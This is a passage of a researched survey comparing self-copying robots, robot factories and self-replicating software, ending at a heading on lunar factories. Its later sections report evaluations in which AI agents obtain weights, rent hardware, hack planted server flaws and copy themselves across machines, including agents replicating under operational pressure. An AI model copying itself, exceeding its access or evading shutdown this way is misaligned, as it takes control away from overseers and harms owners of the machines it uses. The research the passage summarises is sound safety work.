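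The seal starts as a folded, working robot made of five modules, with five more scattered flat around it. It crawls to each spare module, which attaches magnetically, until it is dragging all five. The new modules then fold themselves into a second seal while still attached to the first. The two bodies make opposing movements that break the magnetic connection between them but leave the others intact. The trilobite does the same with three spare modules.

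Zhang and colleagues call this budding, because the parent keeps all its original modules and the offspring consists entirely of new ones. They write the process as

R(O) + E → R(O ∪ E) → R(O) + R(E)

where O is the set of modules in the parent, E is the set of modules it collects, and R means a connected robot made from a set. To check that the parent has not simply given away part of itself, they count the original modules that end up in the parent and the collected modules that end up in the offspring, and divide by the total. Both robots scored 1. If the seal had exchanged one module with its offspring, eight of the ten modules would be in the right place and the score would be 0.8.

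They also require parent and offspring to have the same pattern of connections. The offspring must also fold into the right shape because, as they note, five modules lying flat can be connected in the same pattern as a finished seal. Both folded correctly, and the new seal then made several turns on command.

An operator watched the parent and the spare modules and sent one command at a time from a laptop to step forward, turn left or turn right. The robots have no sensor to confirm that a module has attached, so the operator judged this by eye. The operator also triggered the separation, which then ran as a prepared sequence. This made the experiment less autonomous than the Johns Hopkins robot of 2003, which found its parts and assembled them unaided. However, the seal needs less preparation of its surroundings, with no painted lines or feeding points, and the spare modules can lie scattered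 about. The operator provided the guidance that the Johns Hopkins robot got from lines on the floor. Working without either kind of help would require an onboard camera and a program that can steer by it, and Zhang and colleagues are working on such a system.

It is also hard to say how much of the copying the parent did. The spare modules have their own motors, batteries and programs, and they fold themselves. The frog-cell team checked that no offspring formed without parents, and Penrose's blocks stay single without a first pair. Zhang and colleagues report no comparable test, in which the operator would try to bring the spare modules together without a parent. If that worked nearly as well, the parent would have contributed little to the copying.

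Each body shape succeeded once. The paper does not report how many attempts failed or how long a copy took, although the team recorded collection times. One success shows that the mechanism can work, but it could fail most of the time. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, a team that tried ten times would still have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success.

No one has yet tested whether a copied seal can make another seal. The copy has the same motors, magnets and programs as the original, so there is no obvious reason why it should fail. But docking depends on alignment and battery charge, and either could be worse in the copy.

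A robot can also produce many "generations" without being a replicator. In 2015 a robot arm at the University of Cambridge, known as the "mother robot", built ten generations of small robots from cubes, basing each generation on the best designs from the one before. None of the small robots could build anything, so production would have stopped if the arm had broken down. The Columbia seal has produced only one generation, but its offspring has the equipment to reproduce.

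The table compares the main experiments.

| Experiment | What people supplied | Energy | Control | Time per copy | Did copies make copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose's blocks (1957) | Shaped blocks, a track and a first linked pair | Shaking | The shapes of the blocks | – | Yes, while loose blocks last |
| Johns Hopkins four-part robot (2002–03) | Finished subsystems in known places, painted lines | – | The robot's program | 135 seconds | Yes, according to Suthakorn |
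| Molecubes (2005) | Finished cubes at two feeding points | Contacts in the table | Programs stored in the cubes | 2.5 minutes | – |
| MIT blocks (2005) | Finished blocks | Agitation on an air table | Random collisions and error correction | – | – |
| Johns Hopkins six-part robot (2007) | Six subsystems in partly structured surroundings | – | The robot | – | – |
| Frog-cell balls (2021) | Living cells and fresh dishes | Stores from the egg | None, but people moved and selected the offspring | About a week | In one trial of five |
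| C-shaped frog-cell clusters (2021) | The same, plus hand-cut parents | Stores from the egg | The same | About a week | In all three trials, up to four generations, but as balls |
| Columbia bars (2024) | Finished bars, a platform with a slot | Charged batteries | A person at a keyboard | About 10 minutes, for a robot one bar short | Not shown |
| Robotic Budding (2026) | Finished modules | Charged batteries | A person steering | Not reported | Not yet tested |

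### From joining parts to making them

The experiments show that a machine can assemble finished parts into a working machine with the same body as its own. The 2003 robot did so without an operator, and according to its makers, its copies could do the same. Assembly from finished parts is therefore not what has prevented full replicators from existing.

Freitas and Merkle describe a way to get from there to a full replicator, suggested by the engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel. Engineers would start with a robot made of a few complicated parts, in surroundings that make copying easy. Once it worked, they would double the number of parts, halve the complexity of each, and try again. There has been little progress by this measure. The Johns Hopkins group went from four parts to six between 2003 and 2007, and the Columbia robots of 2024 and 2026 have between three and seven. Going from four parts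 to a million, roughly the number von Neumann had in mind, would take 18 doublings, and each doubling would also require more reliable steps.

Freitas and Merkle list two main disadvantages of modular robots. Each module has to be fairly complex, and in most designs the robot cannot make new ones. The modules of the Columbia seal contain lithium batteries, geared motors, a microcontroller and neodymium magnets, and the factories that make these are much larger and more complicated than the robot. The materials for one bar from *Robot Metabolism* cost more than $200. *Evolution of Things* (2011) goes too far in describing the copying of the modules themselves as unsolved "even in principle", since living cells make all their own components and von Neumann's argument covers machines built from much simpler parts. But the problem remained unsolved in the laboratory experiments described here,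 where no robot made a motor, a battery or a magnet for its copy.

None of them obtained its own energy either. People charged the batteries, powered the table or shook the track, and the frog clusters lived on energy stored in the egg. A copy with a full battery can look independent for an hour or so, but then someone has to charge it, and someone would have to charge all its descendants too. Robots that had to find their own energy would spend part of each lifetime doing so, which would slow copying and leave time for fewer attempts.

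Conditions were also much easier than any outside a laboratory. Kriegman and colleagues turned off the lights over their dishes because the warmth created currents that disturbed the loose cells. Wyder and colleagues kept adjusting their course over 37 attempts, for example by moving an obstacle and flattening the carpet, and the robot first folded itself into a tetrahedron on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. When they dropped robots off a 30-centimetre ledge to test whether they could reassemble themselves, some did, but in other attempts bars rolled away down the slope and the robot could not recover them. Low batteries and lost Wi-Fi connections were among the common causes of failure in their assisted-assembly trials, but someone in the room could change the battery and restart the network.

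## Machines in use: printers, robot factories and why full replicators are rare

The laboratory robots assembled parts that people had made, whereas in the RepRap project, which Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2004, a 3D printer makes the parts and people assemble them. As Jones, Haufe and colleagues explain in *RepRap* (2011), machines can make objects accurately and tirelessly but "fumble at manipulative tasks that would not tax a small child", while people are very good with their hands but have little patience for repetition. Bowyer modelled the arrangement on flowers and bees. People would help the printer reproduce, and in return they could use it to make things they wanted. He gave the designs away so that anyone could build the printer.

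### What a RepRap prints and what its owner buys

Bowyer's team chose a manufacturing process that would help the printer copy itself. They ruled out every kind of printing that needs a laser, because a printer was unlikely to be able to make one. They also avoided cutting metal, since machine tools need massive cast bases to withstand the forces of cutting. Laying down melted plastic takes so little force that much of the printer can itself be plastic.

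Like other desktop printers, the first production model, Darwin, prints its plastic parts but not its motors, electronics or steel rods. The owner has to buy the rest, and an ordinary hardware shop sells nearly all of it except the motors and electronics.

The printer makes 48 per cent of its own parts if nuts, bolts and washers are left out, but only 13 per cent if they are counted, because fasteners make up 73 per cent of the parts. Builders could raise the percentage by gluing the frame together, but the printer would then be harder to repair. The next model, Mendel, had ball bearings added to make it sturdier and stayed at 48 per cent. Owners who replaced these with plain bearings reached 57 per cent. On its website, the RepRap project puts the share at 70 per cent and plans for later versions to print their own circuits, though not their chips. Sells (2009), in *Towards a self-manufacturing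 rapid prototyping machine*, listed motors, cable, the heating element and some of the electronics among the parts that a RepRap was unlikely to make until the far future.

In 2008 a RepRap printed the plastic parts for a second one, which people assembled. On 29 May the new printer made its first part, a belt tensioner for itself. Jones and colleagues report that the new printer worked just as well as its parent. Copies can match their parents because each printer has adjusting screws, which a person sets using callipers. Without this manual adjustment, one printer's inaccuracies could pass to the next.

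Four RepRaps existed at the start of 2008. Two and a half years later, Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500, which works out at a doubling every three months. But they couldn't tell how many had come from other RepRaps, because hobbyists also built printers in other ways and companies sold machines made of laser-cut parts. The printers were fast enough to keep up with this growth. By the published figures, a Mendel needs about 58 hours to print the plastic parts for another Mendel, and it typically runs for several hundred hours before anything goes wrong. People spent the rest of the time buying the other parts, assembling them and getting the machine to work.

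### Robots that help to make robots

FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and machine tools, uses its own robots to make more robots. According to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, robots help cast, press, machine and paint the parts, and the machining plants can run unattended through nights and weekends. In the plants for servo amplifiers, which drive a robot's motors, robots do everything from mounting the circuit boards to testing. At the factory for motor parts, FANUC has automated the whole process from the supply of materials to shipping.

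People at FANUC still work alongside robots to assemble spindles and heavy parts for some of the company's other machines. FANUC describes automatic transport and testing in its robot factory but does not say how much of the assembly people do. Its list of plants includes a foundry, a press shop and a paint shop, but no plant for making chips, magnets or steel.

FANUC was making about 8,000 robots a month during the recovery from the coronavirus pandemic, according to the International Federation of Robotics announcement *FANUC produces 750,000th robot*. That is one every five and a half minutes, day and night. Few of these robots go on to make other robots, because FANUC sells them, mainly to car makers and their suppliers. Samuel Butler thought that if anything reproduces, it is the whole collection of machines. This describes FANUC well if the collection includes its suppliers and staff.

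On 12 September 2026 the Chinese company UBTech started production at a factory in Liuzhou for humanoid robots, which have a roughly human upper body and move on legs or wheels. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that the plant covers 14,000 square metres and can make 10,000 robots a year. UBTech describes production there as "robots building robots". Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’* relays the company's statement that its wheeled Cruzr robots unpack, stack, load and carry materials. *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports that special-purpose machines, robot arms and human workers still do much of the precision assembly. UBTech has not disclosed what share of the work its humanoids do.

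A rough test, taken from work on cellular automata, is to remove the machine and see whether copying stops. If UBTech took the humanoids out of the Liuzhou plant, people or the driverless forklifts already working there could probably carry the parts, and the plant would keep producing robots. If the company took out the robotic arms and the people at final assembly, production would stop.

Sözcü also notes that 10,000 robots a year is a design target and that UBTech may not sustain it. The company aimed to deliver 500 humanoids in 2025, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *UBTECH Humanoid Robot Walker S2 Begins Mass Production and Delivery* (2025).

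The plant can finish a robot every ten minutes because many are on the line at once, each at a different stage, but building each one takes much longer. Every finished robot is tested for more than four hours, so at full speed at least 24 would be in testing at any moment. Another Chinese manufacturer, Leju Robotics, has a pilot line that assembles a small research robot in two hours, while its larger plant in Foshan finishes a robot every 30 minutes, according to Shenzhen Government Online. The Foshan plant also has a capacity of over 10,000 robots a year. It would have to run for about 5,000 hours to make 10,000, whereas the Liuzhou plant would need about 1,700 hours, or some 210 eight-hour shifts.

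Neither figure is a doubling time, because the robots leave for other jobs and the factory does not make another factory.

### How fast people could build robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), published in April by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how quickly robot production could grow if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work. It extrapolates from current growth and from past emergencies such as wartime production, and separately works out which factories, workers and components the industry would need. It assumes that people would run everything, and leaves robots that build robots for later study.

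| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière distrust the six-month doubling time for humanoids because it is measured from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. In the past emergencies most like a sudden demand for robots, output's annual growth factor increased 1.4- to 2.2-fold. American tank production, for example, was growing 2.6-fold a year before the Second World War emergency and 4.5-fold a year after it began. The history of synthetic rubber is a reason not to be too optimistic, since even with wartime urgency and government money the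 United States needed four years to build that industry from almost nothing.

Most components would not hold production back. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 per cent of them. The tightest limit comes from precision reducers, gearboxes that convert the fast, weak turning of a motor into slow, strong movement at a joint. The humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal reducers, among others. Factories make about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids.

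That ceiling is about 30 times the output of 2025. The true ceiling is currently somewhat lower, because other industries also use reducers and robots with elaborate hands could need three times as many. But manufacturers can build more reducer plants. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could quadruple by 2030 even without a rush to expand, and grow ten- to thirtyfold with one.

Building a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an American car plant might take only six to ten months. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible.

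One estimate of the workforce needed to make 10 million humanoids a year is based on the assumption that RoboFab, a factory owned by the American company Agility Robotics, will reach 60 per cent of its target of 10,000 robots a year. At the same output per square foot, 10 million robots would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

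The estimate of how many people would run the factories may be much too low, because it is based on battery and car plants. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with as many workers per robot, all 20 factories would need nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that RoboFab's staffing is heavier than their estimate, but expect large factories to need fewer people per robot. Neither number includes the people who make the motors, reducers and chips.

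Newer production figures are higher but don't establish how fast the industry is growing. *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in Khaleej Times, cites a bank's estimate that about 20,000 humanoids were shipped in 2025, 95 per cent of them by Chinese manufacturers. In July 2026 a Chinese official said the country expected to build more than 100,000 that year. That is more than the 64,000 that doubling every six months from Epoch's figure would give, but it is a forecast, and much of the demand comes from the state. Chinese public bodies spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, compared with $62 million a year earlier.

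Chinese factories also made 635,056 industrial robots between January and July 2026, according to official statistics reported by Global Times. That is more than Epoch's worldwide figure for robotic arms for all of 2025, so the two figures probably cover different things.

In May the components supplier Lingyi iTech opened a plant in Beijing that is due to make 10,000 robots a year at first and 500,000 a year by 2030. Making 500,000 a year would use the world's entire current output of planetary reducers. A manager told reporters on a media tour that the plant had gone from planning to production in four months. A photograph from the same tour, which illustrates Chan (2026), *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*, shows people assembling a robot.

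### Specialised parts and chips

No robot can therefore do the work of the factories that make robots by the thousand. One reason is that a robot contains thousands of parts, many of which need their own tools to make. Jones and colleagues suggest that this is why nobody has built a machine that makes all its own parts. A lathe, for instance, only cuts around an axis, so they concluded that such a machine would not be possible until there was an extremely versatile way of making things.

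3D printing is the nearest thing so far, but it is too coarse for many parts. A RepRap positions its nozzle to within a tenth of a millimetre, and the smallest details it has produced are about 1.5 millimetres across. Makers of precision reducers measure their tolerances in thousandths of a millimetre. A printer can avoid such parts with a simpler design, as the owners with plain bearings did, but a humanoid needs strong, precise joints.

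This obstacle is much smaller for a group of factories than for a single machine. FANUC's plants already make many of a robot's mechanical parts with little human work, because each plant has to do only a few things.

Chips are harder to make than reducers. Denain and Rivière note that reducers, unlike chips, do not need a clean room. Chipmakers work in millionths of a millimetre, in air almost free of dust, with equipment from suppliers in many countries. Even UBTech buys its chips. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that the company's robots contain components from the American chipmaker Texas Instruments, which has bought UBTech humanoids for its own plants. Robots may soon help make chips for robots, but only inside two large companies that have many suppliers.

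For now, chips do little to slow robot production. They are small and easy to ship, and Denain and Rivière do not count them among the parts that limit humanoids. But a robot population cannot grow on its own while it depends on chip deliveries. A designer could leave chips out, as the Johns Hopkins group did with its computer-free robot, but it would be very hard for such a robot to recognise a loose screw, let alone work out why a machine had stopped.

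### Dexterity and repair

If humanoids could do factory work as well as people, robot factories would be easy to staff. Even with as many workers per robot produced as RoboFab, plants that made 10 million robots a year could replace all their workers with about a month's output. This depends on how well humanoids work, and most of the evidence on that comes from their manufacturers.

The most informative trial is at the Chinese company Xiaomi's car factory, where a humanoid robot fits nuts. At first it worked alone for three hours, with 76 seconds for each cycle, and succeeded 90.2 per cent of the time, according to eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial*. By July 2026 its success rate had risen to 98 per cent, one percentage point below the rate for human workers, according to Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid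 task*. However, Xiaomi did not disclose how fast the robot was working by then or how much help it had. The robot succeeded 90 per cent of the time on two other jobs, sorting panels and folding boxes.

Sözcü reports that a UBTech humanoid contains more than 2,000 screws. A worker who fitted each screw with 98 per cent reliability would leave about 40 faults in every robot, and at 99 per cent there would still be about 20. People build working machines at that rate because they, or inspectors after them, notice the faults and fix them.

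Other companies report better results on narrower tasks. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot that completed 2,283 tasks in an electronics factory over eight hours without an error, though a robot that failed once in 1,000 tasks on average would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a run. The same model taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. A sewing robot from Aitu successfully separates pieces of fabric 97 per cent of the time, for one type of fabric and one product. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, said that humanoids do individual steps well but cannot run a whole production flow without people.

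Results are worse where the work varies. According to the Reuters investigation, novice trainers at a training centre in Liuzhou that UBTech equipped may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement out of a humanoid, while experienced trainers may need 50. The German version, cash.ch's *Tech-Unternehmer*, quotes a staff member who said the robots reach about 20 per cent of human speed or productivity on simple tasks. A robot that has mastered a task may fail when the object, the tool or the light changes. People's Daily Online's *Robot 'interns' hit the factory floor in S China's Guangxi* describes a humanoid repeatedly practising one task, picking up a small screw with two fingers.

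Repair is likely to be even harder. A robot on an assembly line repeats the same job thousands of times, but each breakdown may be different, and a repair robot has to find the fault before fixing it. Dust, heat and continuous running also wear out the robots themselves. Xiong Rong, a robotics researcher at Zhejiang University, expects wider use of humanoids to create jobs for people in maintenance and debugging. A full replicator would have to do this work without people, maintaining its furnaces, machine tools and power supply as well as itself.

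### Why a specialised factory is cheaper

Even an engineer who could solve all these problems would have little commercial reason to build a full replicator. RepRap is the best test of this so far, because its designers tried to make copying as cheap as possible.

Bowyer compared a RepRap with an injection-moulding machine that makes 10,000 plastic combs an hour. If the RepRap made one copy of itself and one comb a day, and every copy did the same, then after 18 days the printers would be making more combs than the moulding machine. The arithmetic is right, since 18 doublings give 262,144 printers and the moulding machine makes 240,000 combs a day. But the comparison leaves out the people who would have to buy the motors and assemble the printers.

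Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), an opinion piece on a website for hardware hobbyists, quotes this argument and explains why it failed. Ten years into the project, almost nobody was using a RepRap to make another. Owners spent their time keeping their printers working and printing things they wanted. The writer based this on conversations and knew of no good survey. A set of printed parts had cost about $120 four years earlier, but by 2016 imported sets cost $10 to $20, so running a printer for hours to make one was no longer worthwhile. One reader replied that he had built about a dozen printers, but agreed that falling prices had removed the economic reason to build more.

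Cheap parts also changed the designs. Builders switched to factory-made aluminium frames and slides, which worked better and took less time to adjust, even though the printers could then make a smaller share of their own parts. A few hobbyists instead tried to print as many of the parts as possible. Hackaday's *The Most Self-Replicating RepRap Yet* (2015) describes the Snappy, a printer that snaps together almost entirely from printed pieces. Higher closure was therefore possible, but most people preferred a printer that worked better.

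The same reasoning applies to more capable machines. Suppose a set of tools costs $1 million, lasts ten years and can make the parts for 10,000 robots a year. In a factory, the tools add $10 to the cost of each robot. If every robot must be able to make other robots, each needs its own $1 million set, which sits unused except when the robot is copying itself. A designer could choose smaller, slower tools, but they would have to be many thousands of times cheaper to match the factory's tool cost per robot.

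Robot buyers already favour specialised machines. Conventional robot arms are cheaper and more reliable than humanoids. At Xiaomi's car plant in Beijing, robots do 91 per cent of the assembly process, and more than 700 industrial robots weld, rivet and glue.

Nobody can buy a full replicator at any price, so cost cannot be the whole explanation. There are also technical obstacles, and cost helps to explain why so few engineers are trying to overcome them. Cost would matter much less on the Moon, where every delivery is expensive. Jones and colleagues accept that self-sufficiency makes sense in space, but ask why anyone should want it on Earth, where almost all living things depend on other species.

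### What better AI would change

Better AI would help most with dexterity and repair. Much of the difficulty lies in seeing, planning and adapting, and good software can make up for simple hardware. Denain and Rivière cite the company Physical Intelligence, which has done high-precision tasks with basic grippers. Progress may depend on data. According to cash.ch, people in the industry estimate that robot makers have about 500,000 hours of training data and need about 100 million, though nobody can know how much is needed until a robot works well enough. The staff member in Liuzhou thought that humanoids could catch up with people in two or three years. AI could also diagnose faults and order spare parts, but it would not stop gears from wearing out.

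AI would help less with specialised parts and chips. An AI system might design a robot with fewer parts, or run a chip plant with fewer people, but people or machines must still build the plant, install the equipment and get it working to the required precision. Denain and Rivière already assume unlimited money in their building times, but not unlimited skill, so better planning and robot builders might shorten those times.

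Specialised factories would probably keep their cost advantage even if AI made labour cheaper, because they would benefit from the cheaper labour as replicators would, and would still use their tools more fully. Where transport is cheap, the more likely result is an industry in which robots run mines, chip plants and robot factories that supply one another. Forecasts of a fully automated economy also describe this kind of industry. The industry as a whole could be a full replicator even though no single robot in it would copy itself.

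A RepRap would need much less than that to spread faster. Its scarcest input was people's time, and a household robot that could assemble and adjust printers would do that work instead. Someone would still have to want another printer and pay for its motors and chips.

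## Software that copies itself: computer worms and tests of AI agents

A computer program can copy itself by writing a file to another computer, which costs almost nothing because that computer already has the hardware the copy needs. Computers also copy files exactly and can check the result, so the small failures that ruin a long mechanical process hardly matter, and files don't wear out. This is why self-copying software has been common for decades, while self-copying robots exist only in a few laboratories.

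A program that copies itself can provide all the control the copying needs, but the host computer supplies the body and the power. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) still counts such a program as a replicator, because viruses also depend on their hosts. But computers, unlike a virus's hosts, don't reproduce and are made in factories.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* describes it as the first major attack on a whole network.

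Morris does not seem to have wanted to cause damage. The US appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 said he aimed to demonstrate how weak network security was, and meant the worm to take up little of each computer's time. The harm came from copies building up on the same computer. Each arriving copy checked whether the computer already had one, but one time in seven it stayed anyway, and Morris underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine.

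The next morning, administrators found computers overloaded with what looked like dozens or hundreds of extra processes. New ones appeared faster than anyone could stop them, and restarted machines were overloaded again within minutes. Spafford recounts in *The Internet Worm Incident* that the worm eventually reached thousands of machines and disrupted the internet for many days.

This is a real case of mindless indifference. The worm had no goal that conflicted with anyone's interests, and it caused harm because its copies used processors that people needed. But it could use only hosts its author had planned for. Spafford (1989) explains in *Crisis and aftermath* that it affected only Sun-3 workstations and VAX computers running a version of Berkeley Unix. By early the next day, people had published several ways to contain it.

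### RepliBench

An AI agent might adapt to computers its makers did not foresee. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it operate a computer. To copy itself, it has to transfer its weights and the software that runs them to another computer powerful enough to use them. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model responds.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* broke this down into four abilities:

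- obtaining the model's weights from the computers that hold them
- obtaining money or computing power
- setting up a working copy on another machine
- keeping access to that machine for a long time

The institute tested seven leading models on 20 families of tasks, using simulated versions of outside services where possible. One family tests whether an agent's copy can make another copy.

The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. With only the hardest versions, that fell to nine. This measure is lenient, because a model that succeeds just 7 per cent of the time would meet it. An agent that could retry freely might need only one success, but outside a test a failed attempt could alert somebody.

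The models were good at renting computers through cloud providers' websites and at handling cryptocurrency. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the kind of identity check that financial services use, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. Some models refused to continue after identifying their surroundings as a simulation, so not every failure showed a lack of ability.

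Later models did much better. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models passed 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. The institute still judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions at that time. The tasks were simplified, and a real agent would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. The best models were also weakest at the later stages, which involve setting up copies and keeping them running.

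### Complete copies in 2026

RepliBench tests each ability separately, but Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps in sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working language model there. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

| Model | What it copied | Successful attempts, leaving out refusals | Success rate |
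|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |

The Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them Qwen's to install. The 81 per cent is therefore not a rate of self-replication, because Opus 4.6 was installing a different model, much as the Cambridge "mother robot" built robots unlike itself. The success rate also depends heavily on whether refusals are counted. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 attempts, and with those included it succeeded 7 per cent of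 the time.

In a separate run, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a computer in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, and that copy made another in Finland, which made a third in India. The third copy started up 2 hours and 41 minutes after the run began. Nobody intervened during the run, but as in the robot experiments, people had prepared the surroundings. They had set up servers that each had a suitable processor and a planted security flaw.

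One successful chain does not show how often chains succeed. When Air and colleagues tested the larger Qwen3.5-122B one generation at a time, its success rate fell from 19 per cent to 9 and then to 6. The targets also changed, so the copies may have been no worse than the original. At 6 per cent, a copy would need about 16 attempts on average to produce one successor. That would be impractical for most robots, but a program making one attempt an hour would need less than a day, if it had enough targets and nobody switched it off.

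Outside experts doubt that the result would carry over to well-defended networks. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and thinks that moving about 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every copy would be very noticeable. Air and colleagues accept that their targets lacked normal defences, and expect that the main difficulty outside the laboratory will be finding servers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough.

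In October, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at much cheaper host machines in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They report that a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) ran on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of copying themselves but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order.

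*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes the main test, which used a simulated network of eight machines. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match it by the end of 2026. Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software had started the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. The missing passwords are the most serious of these problems, because real devices may require them. The instructions matter less if the concern is a person releasing such a program on purpose, since that person would also tell it to spread.

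They matter a great deal if the concern is an agent that copies itself unprompted. The institute had found no evidence of that by the end of 2025. An agent might still copy itself to complete an ordinary task. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), which Air and colleagues cite, found that more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of computers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) sets up a similar situation, in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shuts parts of it down. An agent that copied itself there would be trying to do its job rather than to escape or multiply, but without regard for limits on how many copies it should make.

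### Exact copies and copies that change

Hintze points out that a program that copies its weights exactly cannot evolve by natural selection, because its copies never vary. Hintze therefore built tiny language models that reproduce less exactly. Each model produces a text that has two uses, like von Neumann's tape. The text is a program that creates and trains a new model when run. It is also the training data, so the new model learns to produce the same text.

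Hintze followed one line of models for three generations and took 20 offspring texts from each model. Between 14 and 15 were exact copies each time, and every text with an error failed to produce a working model. After Hintze added comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program, a harmless error appeared, and all 20 offspring of that model inherited it. Selection could also improve such models. But they had at most about 1.2 million parameters, compared with 27 billion for the Qwen model that crossed three continents. For a large model, training each offspring would take billions of words or word fragments and days of computing, and in Hintze's test the offspring gained only part of the parent's knowledge.

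The Anthropic experiments suggest an easier way for copies to change than altering their weights. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as high as 84 per cent in later ones, with no change to the weights.

### The supply of host machines

These programs all run on computers that people provide, and none has made a chip or added to the electricity supply. In *Import AI 467*, Clark calls a university prototype "self-sustaining" because it runs its model on the processors of the computers it infects, but people made those processors and keep them powered.

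This makes forecasts of unlimited growth misleading. Palisade's public simulator produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* says that the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets and that Palisade calls the result an upper limit. The figure is for Opus and seems to assume that each copy would be as capable as the original, although in the experiment Opus installed Qwen. If only 10,000 suitable servers were reachable, copying would stop in less than twelve hours. After that, the population could grow only as fast as people connected new ones. Putting several copies on one server would not help much, because they would share its processor, as the copies of the Morris worm did.

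Household devices would allow more copies, but each device can do very little. Anthropic's team needed 15 television boxes, costing about $55 each, to run one 26-billion-parameter model, and it ran slowly. A million such boxes would run about 67,000 copies. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double over a period of days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would lead to about a million in two months, as long as there were enough vulnerable devices to infect.

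People can switch off every one of these machines, but stopping the program may still be hard. The largest models have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. A small model that anyone can download has no central off switch. Owners of infected devices would have to find and clean them faster than the remaining copies spread, and many people would not know that their television was infected.

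A program could also rent more hardware. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. A copy that brought in $20 a day could not cover its own rent, but one that earned or stole $100 a day could pay for itself and at least one more copy, which would give it a reproduction number above one without breaking into other computers.

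RepliBench partly supports this idea, since the models could already rent computers and move cryptocurrency. The identity check stopped them in 2025, but the institute expected better image generators to help later models pass it. Earning enough may be harder, because thousands of copies offering the same service would drive down its price. If they did earn enough, companies would have a reason to build more data centres, and might not know who the customer was. The number of copies could then keep rising, but only as fast as people made chips and supplied power.

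## Design studies and growth models of self-copying industry

A program that spreads from computer to computer still needs people to make the computers. Machines that made their own computers would need mines, smelters, factories and power plants that could build more of themselves. Engineers have been designing small versions of such an industry since 1980, mostly for the Moon, where human workers would be extremely expensive. More recently, researchers have calculated how fast Earth's existing industry could grow if machines did all the work.

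### NASA's lunar factory

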